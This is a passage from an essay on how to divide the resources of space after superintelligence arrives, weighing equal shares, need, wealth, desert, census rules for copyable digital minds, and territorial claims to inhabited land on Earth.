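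Equal value is easier to achieve than equal quantities. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown treats an equal share of the money value of the Earth's resources as a workable rule for applying the vaguer ideal of resource equality. Under such a rule, the city could hold a third of the galaxies if it paid the others for everything above its 1%.

In *Natural Rights and Natural Stuff* (2012), an essay for a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog symposium on land, the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack rejects the idea of an equal right to raw materials. He argues that those who assert such a right bear the burden of proof, since almost everyone feels that killing or enslaving a person wrongs that person, while few feel as strongly about unowned rock. He also argues that a general principle of equality strong enough to support the right would apply to people's bodies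 and talents too. This would make some people part-owners of others, which Steiner cannot accept.

Mack also doubts that anyone could calculate the shares. The price of coal in a hillside reflects the cost of digging it out and the inventions that made coal useful, so dividing that price equally partly shares out other people's work. In *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack*, Vallentyne (2013) agrees that raw materials have value only because of what people might do with them. He would still measure a share by the price that rights over the unimproved resource would fetch in a competitive market or a suitable auction. This seems a fair but partial answer, because bidders subtract the cost of their own future work from their offers but not the value of earlier inventions that benefit them all. Sunlight is easier to price than coal because it varies less in quality.

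Another of Mack's objections applies to space with little change. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer worried that if individuals could own all the land, everyone else could live on Earth only with the owners' permission. Mack replies that an equal share is little help to someone who isn't on or near it. A person with twenty distant galaxies and no home on Earth would have this problem, so even with equal shares of space, people would still need some separate protection on Earth.

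Mack thinks joint ownership would create a tyranny even harder to escape than the one Spencer feared from private owners. A single owner of all land could raise rents until tenants gained almost nothing from their work, and could make political obedience a condition of every lease. An enforcing AI that held the galaxies in trust for humanity and leased them out would have the same power.

Egalitarians have their own reason to object to equalising the benefits of natural resources. The paper *Natural Resources* points out that this rule would make Nigeria, which is rich in resources but poor overall, pay Switzerland. People also inherit money, patents and useful native languages without having earned them, so someone who cares about undeserved advantages has no reason to equalise natural resources alone. Steiner partly answers this by treating genes as a natural resource and taxing parents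 on the value of their children's genes, but *Natural Resources* replies that gifted children would still earn more. It proposes guaranteeing everyone the resources they need for their basic rights, then using resource taxes to reduce overall inequality, which could mean very unequal payments.

The objection is much weaker when the new stock is far larger than all existing wealth. In the example, if the three communities divided a thousandfold expansion equally per person, everyone would gain about $30 million. A federation citizen would end up with $29.7 million and a city resident with $30.7 million. Equal shares of the new resources would therefore make total holdings nearly equal.

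### Need

Risse holds that the earth is owned in common, but he does not infer that it should be divided equally. He compares it to a village common, which every villager could use but none could claim as a private plot. On his principle, a distribution of natural resources is just only if everyone can use them to satisfy basic needs, or lives under a property system that offers the same opportunity another way. In an earlier paper on climate change, *Who Should Shoulder the Burden?* (2008), he also denied that common ownership gives everyone an equal right to use the atmosphere.

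Risse's case against equal division rests partly on the lack of a common measure for resources as different as water and oil. Arash Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the "Common Ownership of the Earth" Thesis*, replies that people can often tell which of two divisions is more equal without being able to define perfect equality. He also denies that Risse has described a kind of ownership, because owners can normally collect rent and keep others out, while Risse's co-owners can only use what they need. Abizadeh would call this a moral limit on any property system. The difference matters once people are rich, because a part-owner of the galaxies would still be due a share of the income, while someone with only a right to meet basic needs would be due nothing more.

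Meeting basic needs would take very little of the available energy. Risse counts physical health and the mental competence to choose and deliberate as basic needs. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), a response to his work, objects that this is vague because what counts as a need may depend on how developed a community is. But even if everyone in the three communities needed as much energy as an average American uses now, around 10 kilowatts, together they would need only about one part in 38 trillion of the Sun's output. Every rule in the table gives every community far more than that, so a principle that requires only meeting basic needs gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

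A principle that gives priority to the worst off doesn't stop at a threshold. *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011) compares three schemes that differ on this point. Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend would tax the use of resources at a flat rate to end severe poverty, and Steiner's fund would pay everyone the same. The paper's own proposal, the Global Share, would tax larger users or owners at higher rates where possible and favour people more the worse off they are.

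In the example, the strictest form of priority would give every new dollar to whoever had least. The federation's citizens would first catch up with the monks, and both would catch up with the city once total wealth had grown about 34-fold. Everyone would then be equally well off, and the rule would divide each further dollar equally. So after a very large expansion of wealth, priority to the worst off gives almost the same result as equality, provided that everyone benefits equally from a dollar.

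People do not all benefit equally, and need becomes decisive again if it includes a longer life. No amount of energy is enough for someone who needs to go on living indefinitely. If all minds ran on 20 watts, equal claims to life would again mean equal shares. But if the city's residents had enlarged their minds until each used 2,000 watts, equal lifespans would require a hundred times as much energy for each resident as for a monk. The monks could fairly ask why they should receive less energy to make that possible.

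### Communities with expensive aims

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar complaint in *What Is Equality?* (1981), a pair of essays on what egalitarians should try to equalise. He argued that equal satisfaction would require giving more to a man who had deliberately acquired a taste for fine claret and plovers' eggs, because ordinary food no longer satisfied him. Dworkin found this unacceptable. He proposed that people start with equal resources and then decide how to use them, knowing that whatever they use is unavailable to others. He treated disabilities differently because they limit what people can do with their resources and are not ambitions they endorse. Steiner uses Dworkin's terms for the resulting standard, "ambition-sensitive and endowment-insensitive".

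Dividing resources so that every community is equally satisfied would treat the monastery badly. If the monks were content with one star and the city's residents each needed a thousand galaxies of sculpture to be equally content, the monks would receive far less because they wanted less. Every community would also have a reason to develop grander aims before the division. A superintelligent AI might detect people who only pretended to have such aims, but it could not accuse parents of pretending if they sincerely raised their children to want more.

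Children born into a religion that requires enormous temples are the difficult case, because they did not choose to need them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against Dworkin that some people can't help having expensive tastes, and that it is unfair to leave them worse off because of bad luck. Dworkin answered that believers don't see their faith as bad luck and would not take a pill to be rid of it, so they can hardly ask to be compensated for it. This reply is convincing for most religions and artistic ambitions, but less so for cravings that people wish they didn't have.

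A way of life can also require more resources per person just because few people share it. If a probe programme needs the same resources whether it is run for 1,000 monks or a federation of a billion people, each monk must contribute a million times as much as each federation citizen. The monks' aims may be no grander than anyone else's, and having fewer people to share the burden is a better argument for extra help than having an expensive taste.

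### Equal shares per community

High fixed costs are one reason to count communities as well as people. Another is that such an order exists to let different ways of life continue, and small groups may fear that dividing by population will give large ones permanent power over them. The United Nations General Assembly gives every member state one vote, whatever its population, for a similar reason.

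Giving every community the same number of galaxies is harder to defend than giving each an equal vote, because each monk would be a million times richer than a citizen of the federation. The rule is also easy to exploit. If the federation split into a million communities of 1,000 people before the division, its former citizens would hold 99.9998% of the galaxies and the city would get 0.0001%. The city would have to split too, and once everyone had split into groups of the smallest permitted size, equal shares per community would be the same as equal shares per person.

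Supporters could reply that only communities on a list drawn up in advance should count, but then the shares would depend entirely on which communities happened to be listed. A more modest version reserves part of the stock for communities as such. That part would have to be very small, because dividing just 1% of the galaxies equally among the three communities would still give each monk about 67,000 galaxies. Setting aside only 0.0003% would double what the monks get under equal shares per person.

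### Existing wealth

People who favour dividing new resources by present wealth can argue that today's owners got most of what they have by work, trade or gift, that their savings will finance the expansion, and that proportional shares leave everyone's relative position unchanged. *If the stars were given out today* applies this rule to figures from the bank UBS. People would receive about 4.4 million stars in the reachable universe for each dollar they own. If settlement stopped at the Milky Way, they would receive one star for about every $4,500. People with less than $10,000, who are almost 40% of the population covered, would then average 0.16 stars each, while millionaires would average 400.

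Nozick's theory does not support dividing unowned stars in proportion to wealth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he defends a historical account of just holdings and opposes doctrines that try to make the distribution fit a pattern. Allocation in proportion to wealth is such a pattern. A just title to a factory covers only the factory, so its owner would still have to acquire the stars in some legitimate way. Investors in a probe programme have a claim that people who spent the same fortune on yachts lack, but it extends only to a return on what they invested.

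Some present fortunes also came from conquest or theft, and on Nozick's own account their owners may not be entitled even to what they hold now. The better case for the wealth rule is practical, since rich groups that fear losing their rank could block an agreement. How much to offer them depends on their bargaining power and on whether present wealth would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

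### Desert

Other claimants would base their shares on what they have contributed. Locke wrote that God gave the world to "the Industrious and Rational", and estimated that labour accounts for at least nine-tenths of the value of useful products, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. Engineers who built the first probes could similarly argue that the galaxies would be worthless to everyone without their work.

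The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on egalitarianism sets out a standard objection to desert, that no one deserves their birth family, innate abilities or starting place in society, although all of these strongly affect how people's lives turn out. A defender of desert can answer that effort and choice still count for something. Steiner thinks most people would readily let the singer Luciano Pavarotti keep what he earned through his own discipline, but would be less sure about what he owed to his parents' training and least sure about what he owed to his genes.

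That would justify rewarding the part of a contribution that came from effort, but it doesn't show that the reward should be a fixed fraction of the universe. Mack's point about coal also applies here, since a probe's value would come from centuries of work by an enormous number of people, most of them now dead. If a superintelligent AI designed and built the probe, very little of the labour would be human. Even very generous rewards would use up little of the stock. A thousand engineers could receive a thousand galaxies each, fifty times an ordinary person's equal share, and 99.995% of the stock would remain to be divided on some other ground.

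### A floor and a rule for the rest

A rule can combine these grounds by allocating part of the stock on each. Bostrom and colleagues offer three criteria for judging how any arrangement distributes the gains from superintelligence. The first is *universal benefit*. The development of superintelligence would expose everyone to risk, including a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she share in the benefit if it goes well, regardless of who owns the galaxies. If the main risk is death and everyone faces about the same chance of it, everyone should arguably get about the same compensation.

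Their second criterion, epsilon-magnanimity, covers ideals as well as incomes. Under it, any aim should succeed if it takes only a minute fraction of the resources and people's main objection is that it uses them. They argue for this partly from moral uncertainty. A decision-maker who thinks the monks' values have even a small chance of being right can give them a share while taking almost nothing from anyone else.

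The third is *continuity*, which guards against two kinds of shift: *concentration*, in which wealth or power ends up in fewer hands, and *permutation*, in which people's future positions become less closely linked to their present ones. Bostrom and colleagues ask only that neither be larger than necessary, so continuity doesn't give the rich a right to keep their rank.

Each simple rule does badly on at least one criterion. Division by personal wealth preserves everyone's rank but gives nothing to a person who owns nothing, so it fails the criterion of universal benefit. Equal shares per person benefit everyone and reduce concentration, but a large enough expansion would erase almost all of the city's present lead. Equal shares per community would give a third of the galaxies to a thousand monks, and first occupation could give all of them to one group.

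Suppose the three communities set aside 5% of the galaxies for equal shares per person and divided the remaining 95% by wealth. Everyone, including the destitute, would be guaranteed about one galaxy. The average monk would have 33, the average city resident 634 and the average federation citizen 14. This satisfies universal benefit and basic needs and keeps present ranks, but the gap between city and federation barely narrows, from 50 to 1 to about 46 to 1. If they divided half the galaxies equally and half by wealth, the gap would be about 21 to 1.

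A small floor is easy to defend but leaves most of the disagreement unresolved, because someone who thinks that wealth gives no claim to unowned galaxies will still object to how the other 95% is divided. The size of the floor also depends on who is entitled to it. Bostrom and colleagues' universal benefit covers everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence, and anyone else whom the transition could harm. The communities could count the people alive on a given day and know what each would receive. If they promised one galaxy to everyone who would ever be born, they could not know whether 20 billion galaxies would be enough.

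## Shares by headcount when populations can grow or be copied

The enforcing AI could recalculate headcount shares as populations change, so that each new person gets the same share as everyone else alive. This avoids an open-ended promise to future people, but it also rewards communities for growing, at the expense of those that don't.

### Two communities that start level

Suppose two communities have equal populations and each hold half of the resources. One doubles every 30 years, which takes about four children per couple, and the other stays the same size. After 300 years, the growing community is 1,024 times as large as the other. If the enforcing AI then redivides the resources by headcount, the growing community gets 99.9% of them.

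Each person then has about 1/512 of what each founder had. If shares had been frozen at the start, each member of the steady community would still have the original amount, and each member of the growing one would have 1/1,024 of it. Redividing by headcount therefore only doubles what each member of the growing community has, while each member of the steady one loses 99.8%.

Small communities have the strongest incentive to grow, because outsiders supply nearly all of each newcomer's share. In the earlier example of a monastery of 1,000, a city of 10 million and a federation of 1 billion, outsiders would supply 99.9999% of a new monk's share and 99% of a new city resident's, but only 1% of a new federation citizen's.

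People who care only about their own comfort gain nothing from adding members, since each newcomer slightly reduces their share too. The incentive to grow affects communities that want a larger total share, perhaps to create more happy lives or to feel safer from a neighbour, and anyone who can count on newcomers to use their shares as the founders wish.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) raises the idea of releasing space resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. A variant would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell, 1,000 light years thick, to a later competition or civic process. The cloning objection, made in July 2026, is that people could win the later rounds by cloning themselves or by secretly raising offspring who share their aims. The first shell has seven times the volume of the initial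 sphere and the second has 19 times, so the reward for having multiplied would increase with each round.

If the 10% stages were divided by headcount, the growing community would get half of the first release and 91% of the release a century later. After a millennium, the steady community would get about one ten-billionth of the release.

### From decades to minutes

Minds that run on computers, called *digital minds*, could multiply much faster than people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that the copy is an adult from the start. Copying might take minutes on idle computers. Once those were full, the population could grow only as fast as someone built more, but the copies' own work could pay for the new machines. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital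 populations could change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations would in centuries.

*The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay that draws on Forethought's research, puts the growth of the effective AI population at about 25-fold a year, or one doubling every 79 days. Today's AI systems have no claim to galaxies, but this rate can be compared with human population growth.

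| Doubling time | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Time for the monastery to outnumber the city and federation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 300 years | 600 years |
| 79 days | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days |
| 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The last row would require an enormous amount of idle hardware, but a short burst of copying just before a new division would change the result.

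Shulman and Bostrom list rapid reproduction among the ways that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses individuals who have stronger claims with groups that have more claimants. The objection is right. Under a headcount rule, a mind that could enjoy a galaxy a million times as much as any human still counts once, so only copying would increase its group's share.

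Population growth alone could still be fatal to humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. As the minds multiply, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive and towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. Equal shares of sunlight would shrink in the same way. If a digital mind ran on 20 watts, the Sun could power about 2 × 10²⁵ of them, or 51 doublings of today's population of 8.2 billion. A human body uses about 100 watts, so humans living on equal shares would starve more than two doublings before the population reached that limit.

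### Why expansion into space cannot keep up

Probes that spread in all directions at the speed of light reach a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. The volume doubles whenever the radius grows by 26%, which takes 2.6 years at a radius of 10 light years and 260 years at 1,000 light years. Once the radius passes about 115 light years, a population that doubles every 30 years grows faster than the space available to it.

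At 20 watts each, such a population would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,500 years. If every star were like the Sun, the population would need the output of all 2 × 10²¹ stars in Ord's 20 billion galaxies after another 71 doublings, 3,660 years from now. By then, even light-speed probes would have covered less than a twentieth of the Milky Way's width. If the population doubled every day, it would need that much energy after four months, long before any probe could reach the nearest star.

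Better estimates of the cosmic endowment would barely change this. Bostrom and colleagues' range for the number of reachable stars starts at 10¹⁸, while Ord's goes up to 10²³. The difference is a factor of 100,000, but a population that doubles every 30 years would grow by that factor in about 500 years.

### An enforcing AI that rewards the fastest growers

Even if most communities chose to stay small, that would not protect them from those that grew. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that unregulated competition could favour beings that give up everything we value in life to reproduce more efficiently. He thinks preventing this would take a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes a version of this competition in space, where agents that use resources for anything other than copying themselves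 gradually lose out to those that don't. He names three conditions that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or defences good enough that communities can ignore their competitors.

An enforcing AI could provide the first of these conditions and perhaps the third. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes such an enforcer for every settled star system, partly because a free-for-all might favour "locust" values that aim only to acquire and consume resources. But updating shares as headcounts change would undo this protection. Fast-growing communities would not need to attack a neighbour with a stable population, because the enforcing AI would transfer the neighbour's resources to whoever had grown most.

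### A fixed census date

The communities could remove the incentive to multiply by giving shares only to people alive on a particular day. That day would have to have passed before they announced it, or people would rush to copy themselves before the deadline. After 33 doublings, one person would have more copies than there are people on Earth today.

One candidate for the headcount's cutoff date is the day superintelligence arrives. Everyone alive then would have borne the risk, which is a good reason to compensate them but a weak reason to leave nothing for people born a year later.

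People born later would lose out, since they would own only what others gave or left to them. That could still be plenty for a long time. If someone's 2.4 galaxies were split equally among 1,024 descendants, each would have more than 200 million stars. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that everybody might be guaranteed at least one quadrillionth of all accessible resources. A commenter on *AI 2040* put an equal share today at about a ten-billionth, which is 100,000 times that minimum. In a community that doubled every 30 years, the average share would fall below the minimum after about 500 years.

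Freezing only a small part of the stock would leave more for later arrivals. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of the resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. With 20 billion galaxies, this would give each person alive today about 24 million stars, however many digital minds there were. The compromise would not settle how the digital minds should divide the other 99.99%, and under a headcount rule those that copied themselves fastest would still get the most.

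A census that fixed shares but not votes would probably not last, because copies could become a majority and vote for a new census. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a democracy that gives votes to digital minds must deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let people gain political power by paying for copies.

### Shares that pass down family lines

In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues describe the option of splitting a parent's voting rights with each new child or copy, so that the total for each "clan" stays constant. Resources could be split the same way. If a person made 1,023 copies, the person and each copy would hold 1/1,024 of the original share, and nobody outside the clan would lose anything. Unlike a simple census, this would give people born later a legal right to part of their parents' shares, so they would not depend on their parents' generosity.

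But their shares would depend on how many siblings they had. Suppose people without siblings marry each other and have one child each. Every child then inherits two parents' shares, so the inheritance doubles with each generation. In families that have four children every generation, it halves each time. After ten generations, someone from the small families would have about a million times as much as someone from the large ones, though neither chose how many children their ancestors had.

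Long lives would make it harder for parents to divide their shares among their children. If a mother gave each new child half of what she had left, the first would get a half, the second a quarter and the tenth less than a thousandth. She could instead divide everything equally again after each birth, but the older children would lose part of their shares each time.

### A duty to endow each new person

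In most developed countries, the state supports children whose parents cannot. Bostrom and colleagues think this system would collapse if some parents could create any number of children. They suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough for it to live adequately without further help. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest requiring parents to post a bond before having a child.

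An endowment duty would protect new people from destitution, but by itself it would hardly limit their numbers, since a digital mind might need only 20 watts. If each new mind could then claim an equal share of the common stock, someone making copies would gain a full share for every 20 watts they provided. The duty therefore removes the incentive to grow only if newcomers have no further claim on other people's resources.

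People who want children but have little to give them would lose most. The duty would also favour copying over ordinary parenthood. If a human child needed the 10 kilowatts that an average American uses now, endowing that child would take as much energy as endowing 500 digital minds.

Some people would break the rule. If the enforcing AI made everyone else support the resulting children, the parents would gain by breaking it. If nobody supported the children, they would suffer for what their parents did. Making the parents pay for the support would avoid both problems for as long as they had enough money.

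Bostrom and colleagues would also allow occasional "free" births to help people who could not afford an endowment, provided that the population grew no faster than the economy. If the economy grew only through expansion at the speed of light, the population could grow by 0.3% a year when the frontier was 1,000 light years away, but by only 0.0003% a year when it was a million light years away. Poorer people in later generations would therefore have far fewer chances to become parents.

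### Counting copies as one claimant

One reply to the cloning objection was to treat all clones of a person as the same entity. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, and that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person. Bostrom and Shulman add that copies can be more alike than a person's much younger and older selves, so closely related copies might hold some rights jointly.

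Making copies split a single share would leave them worse off. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If that is right, two copies have twice the needs of one, but each would have half as much to live on.

Copies also grow apart. After a century in different communities, two of them might share little except their early memories, and treating them as one person would be like treating identical twins as one. But if copies became separate claimants after a fixed period, people would copy themselves and wait, and if the rule instead depended on how similar the copies were, people would edit them to be different enough. Bostrom and colleagues foresee a similar tactic in voting, in which digital beings create surrogates designed to share their voting preferences while meeting the legal requirements for a vote.

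The rule would also fail to cover children who are not copies but reliably serve their parents' aims. The reply to the cloning objection was that forcing such loyalty on children could violate their rights. That reply may work for extreme cases, but a system that lets communities raise children in their own faith can hardly forbid parents to pass on their aims.

Bostrom and colleagues also mention the economist Robin Hanson's idea of giving digital minds more votes the faster they run. If shares worked this way, a thousand slow copies would count for no more than one mind running a thousand times as fast, so a mind would gain nothing by splitting into slower copies. But speed costs money, so the rich could get larger shares than the poor by running faster.

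### Limits on reproduction

If the communities want equal shares that include everyone born later and never shrink, they must limit their populations. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that lets humans turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would then restrict births, for example by issuing permits under a quota. They argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce that fast.

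The quota would hurt people who wanted more children than it allowed and communities that regard large families as a religious duty. Philosophers disagree about whether the people who are never born lose anything. Someone who thinks morality is about making existing people happy would say no, while a community that wants as many happy lives as possible would see a tight quota as an enormous loss.

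The enforcing AI would also have to know about every new mind, including those created in secret. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. To limit the intrusion, they suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else. Even so, the AI would be looking inside every computer in communities whose internal life it was supposed to leave alone.

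An endowment duty would need the same surveillance. Protecting a division based on a fixed census would need much less, because a secret copy would have no claim to anyone else's resources. A census with inheritance down family lines therefore looks like the best basis for dividing the stock, but without an endowment duty, people could create children with almost nothing to live on.

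## Dividing inhabited land on Earth

The enforcer can divide galaxies according to a fixed census because nobody lives in them, but most habitable land on Earth already has residents, and several groups may regard the same place as home.

Communities that make their own laws need territory as well as property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* defines territory as an area of *jurisdiction*, the right to make and enforce laws, whereas a landowner holds a plot under somebody else's laws. Even if the enforcing AI gave every person 1.8 hectares, it would still have to decide who governs each hectare. That decision raises what philosophers call the particularity question: why should this group govern this place rather than another just as good?

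Risse compares a state's population with the value of its natural resources, and argues that states with few people relative to their resources are not entitled to turn migrants away. His critics reply that this favours intensive use. An AI enforcing his standard would treat a forest that a people deliberately leaves alone as under-used, and would open it to newcomers.

### Who has a right to a place

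In *Climate Displacement and Territorial Justice*, the political theorist Anna Stilz (2024) argues that people have an *occupancy right* to the place where they live now, because their work, worship and friendships depend on it. They may live there permanently, use it, and return if they are expelled. Groups with shared political commitments may also govern themselves, provided that they respect basic rights. But no state's sovereignty is absolute, because everyone else must have somewhere to enjoy the same things. An AI that followed Stilz would protect residents more firmly than borders, and would ask communities with plenty of land to make room for people who had none.

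Occupancy gives little guidance on where the borders should go, since neighbours live their lives across overlapping but different areas. It may also favour farmers over nomads, an objection that *Occupancy rights* raises against Stilz. *A Forward-Looking Justification of Territorial Rights* points out that people can often carry out religious and economic plans tied to a place without governing it, which is the most awkward problem for a group that wants its own laws. The AI could guarantee a minority its homes and temples but leave it under its neighbours' parliament. To explain why that would be wrong, Stilz needs the separate value of self-determination.

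The British philosopher David Miller argues that territory should belong to nations. Over generations, a nation irrigates fields, builds cities, buries its dead and puts up monuments, which makes the land especially valuable to its members. Miller argues that the nation needs jurisdiction over the land to preserve this value. To apply his theory, the AI would have to compare what rival nations had put into a place. Miller expects such comparisons to settle most disputes, and would accept shared sovereignty in some others. One objection is that neighbourhoods and subcultures also shape places, so it is unclear why only nations should qualify. In a world of many small communities, that might be a reason to extend his theory to smaller groups.

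In *Land, Conflict, and Justice*, Kolers, like Miller, bases territorial rights on a group's attachment to its land, but he thinks most Western theories of land assume one culture's idea of what land is for. He gives territorial rights to *ethnogeographic communities*, groups that share a conception of land and whose ways of using it are closely connected. A community earns these rights through *plenitude*, or fullness, which requires that the place be varied and distinctive in ways the community can recognise, and that the community plan to keep it so. Kolers sees little variety when he drives through rural Kentucky, but people who live there could map it and solve its drainage problems. To resolve a dispute over a place, he would first ask what is there and who knows about it, rather than who believes it is sacred.

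An enforcing AI could easily test that knowledge, though newcomers with good AI advisers might soon pass too. Two long-established groups claiming the same land could also both pass. Kolers holds that a competing right rules out independent statehood. Under that rule the AI would refuse statehood to both groups, but it would need some other rule to decide what to give them.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cara Nine argues in *Global Justice and Territory* (2012) that a group gains a claim to land by building just institutions on it. Its members must share a conception of justice and be able to meet people's basic needs. The reviewer thinks this is too demanding, because societies that are decent but not fully just would have no right to territory. Applying this standard would also require the enforcing AI to judge each community's internal life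 before granting it land.

### Land that was taken by force

Many people live where they do because one group drove out another generations ago. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, who follows Locke, holds that rights to land pass to heirs and survive the deaths of both thieves and victims. On his view, settler states wronged indigenous peoples by annexing their land and by ruling them without consent. An AI applying this principle would have to trace titles back for centuries, and Simmons doesn't explain what it should do about the settlers' descendants.

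Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher descended from settlers in New Zealand, thinks changed circumstances can cancel some of these claims. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), he imagines groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Group F forces its way into group G's waterhole, which is unjust because F already has its own. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole nearby. G would now have to share its water even if F had never invaded, so F's presence is no longer unjust, although F may still owe G compensation for the invasion.

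Waldron's real example is the British Crown's purchase of most of New Zealand's South Island from the Maori tribe Ngai Tahu. The Crown paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron accepts that this was a serious injustice. But New Zealand now has about twenty times as many people as in 1840, and farming, roads and cities have transformed the land. He concludes that the descendants may deserve an apology and at least symbolic compensation, but that justice does not require returning the land.

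Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, replies that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible, and that colonised Australia may not meet the conditions for it. The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson objects that the wrongs are still going on, according to the abstract in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011). If so, there is no purely historic injustice for circumstances to supersede. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* argues that the claim to reparation survives even where the return of land is no longer required.

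Abundance might revive some claims to return. In another version of the waterhole story, the invaders' children would die of thirst on the way to a distant waterhole, so G must share until they can move elsewhere. If everyone could have a good home somewhere in the solar system, the settlers' descendants could no longer claim to need the land to live. Their better argument would be Stilz's, that they have built their lives there.

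Waldron also allows that the circumstances an injustice creates can help supersede it. A group that expected a division could exploit this by seizing land and raising children on it. A cutoff date in the past would remove that incentive, as it would with a census.

### A minority that wants its own laws

Suppose a region of a million people includes a religious minority of 100,000 that wants to govern itself. In one valley, 60,000 members of the minority live among 40,000 other people.

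If the AI let the valley secede, the new community's laws would bind 40,000 people who didn't want them, and another 40,000 members would still live outside. The number of people under unwanted laws would fall only from 100,000 to 80,000. A tighter border might reduce that number further. If the upper valley contains 45,000 members and 10,000 others, a border around it would leave 55,000 members outside and 10,000 unwilling people inside, or 65,000 in all. Members from elsewhere could then move in if they found homes.

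The 10,000 might want to secede in turn, and so might their own dissenters. Steiner would accept states with holes where groups have seceded, but each hole makes shared roads, drains and courts harder to run. Simmons suggests that a dissenter deep inside a state would do best to swap land with someone at its edge. This could help a few farmers, but probably not a whole town.

The minority could also try to buy the land. If the 10,000 formed 4,000 households and each had a 99% chance of accepting a good offer, about 40 would refuse, and the last few could demand almost any price. Even buying all the land would give the minority only property rights. On Simmons's reading of Locke, the state keeps its jurisdiction over land when the owner sells, so the region would have to agree separately to give up its authority.

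If an AI checked only whether the buyer and owner had agreed to a land sale, tenants could lose their homes without having any say. Jurkevics (2022) reports in *Land Grabbing and the Perplexities of Territorial Sovereignty* that large purchases by foreign investors covered about 56 million hectares in 2008–2010 alone, roughly the area of France, and displaced people who lived there.

Abundance may make homes harder to buy. Someone with $50,000 and the strongly satiable utility used earlier would benefit a great deal from more money. After an expansion that left them with $30 million, they would be within one six-hundredth of their maximum utility. If losing their home would lower their utility by more than that remaining gap, they would not sell at any price.

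Relocation with compensation still requires every owner's consent unless the AI is willing to force people out. Nine finds forced relocation untenable even to give people fairer access to resources, and Stilz's occupancy right rules it out here. But the minority could move voluntarily, and Stilz has worked out rules for communities that climate change drives from their land. Under these rules, a majority of residents must vote to go. The community then receives a grant for housing and shared buildings, while anyone who prefers to go elsewhere gets a smaller payment. Groups could rank the available sites, and an algorithm like those that match new doctors with hospitals could assign each group a site.

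In 2016, Shishmaref, an Inupiat village in Alaska with houses sliding into the sea, voted to move. Stilz argues that the United States should pay to resettle the villagers together where they can hunt and govern themselves, even if dispersing them in urban housing would be cheaper. The minority in the valley has a weaker claim on public money because nobody is making its land uninhabitable. It would also need a large site. An equal share of the Earth's land for 100,000 people is 1,800 square kilometres, and most empty areas of that size are desert, mountain or tundra.

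Moving gradually would be easier. Stilz thinks older people are entitled to help continuing the lives they have built, but that the young have no claim to exactly the same options as their ancestors. So new households could settle at the new site while their parents stayed behind. But if medicine allowed people to live for thousands of years, the older generation might never leave the old site.

### Newly built land

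The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed creating land in space, where there were no residents to displace. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he described cylinders, built mostly from lunar material, that would spin to simulate gravity on their inner surface. The smallest would house 10,000 people. O'Neill estimated its cost at about $31 billion in 1972 dollars, or $3 million per settler, and thought it could be ready by 1988. A second model, 3.2 kilometres long, would house 100,000 to 200,000 people, enough for the entire minority. The largest, 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across, would house up to 20 million.

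O'Neill was far too optimistic about the dates, but a civilisation able to dismantle Mercury could presumably build his cylinders. Windows would take up half the curved surface of the largest one, leaving about 320 square kilometres of land. If only the minority lived there, each member would have about a third of a hectare. *Space Settlements*, the report of a 1975 NASA study for which O'Neill was technical director, estimated that material from the asteroids could create new land with about 3,000 times the Earth's area.

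Whether a cylinder could replace a homeland depends partly on what people are entitled to keep. Stilz discusses the philosopher Matthew Lister's argument that the Yupik of Alaska have no right to continue a particular way of life as climate change undermines it, so long as they have a range of good lives open to them. By that standard, a comfortable cylinder would be enough for anyone. Stilz answers that destroying the projects people have organised their lives around harms them in ways that are hard to compensate. This seems right for people who are forced to leave, because engineers could copy a valley's climate and streets but could make only replicas of its graves.

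For dissenters who choose to go, a cylinder is much closer to one of Alexander's empty islands. Their children could come to know it as intimately as Kolers requires, and it would then be a homeland. But cheap new land could give majorities an excuse to refuse every request for autonomy and tell dissenters to leave. Stilz holds that people who move give up their occupancy rights only if they had a fair chance to stay.

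### Dividing a valley by points

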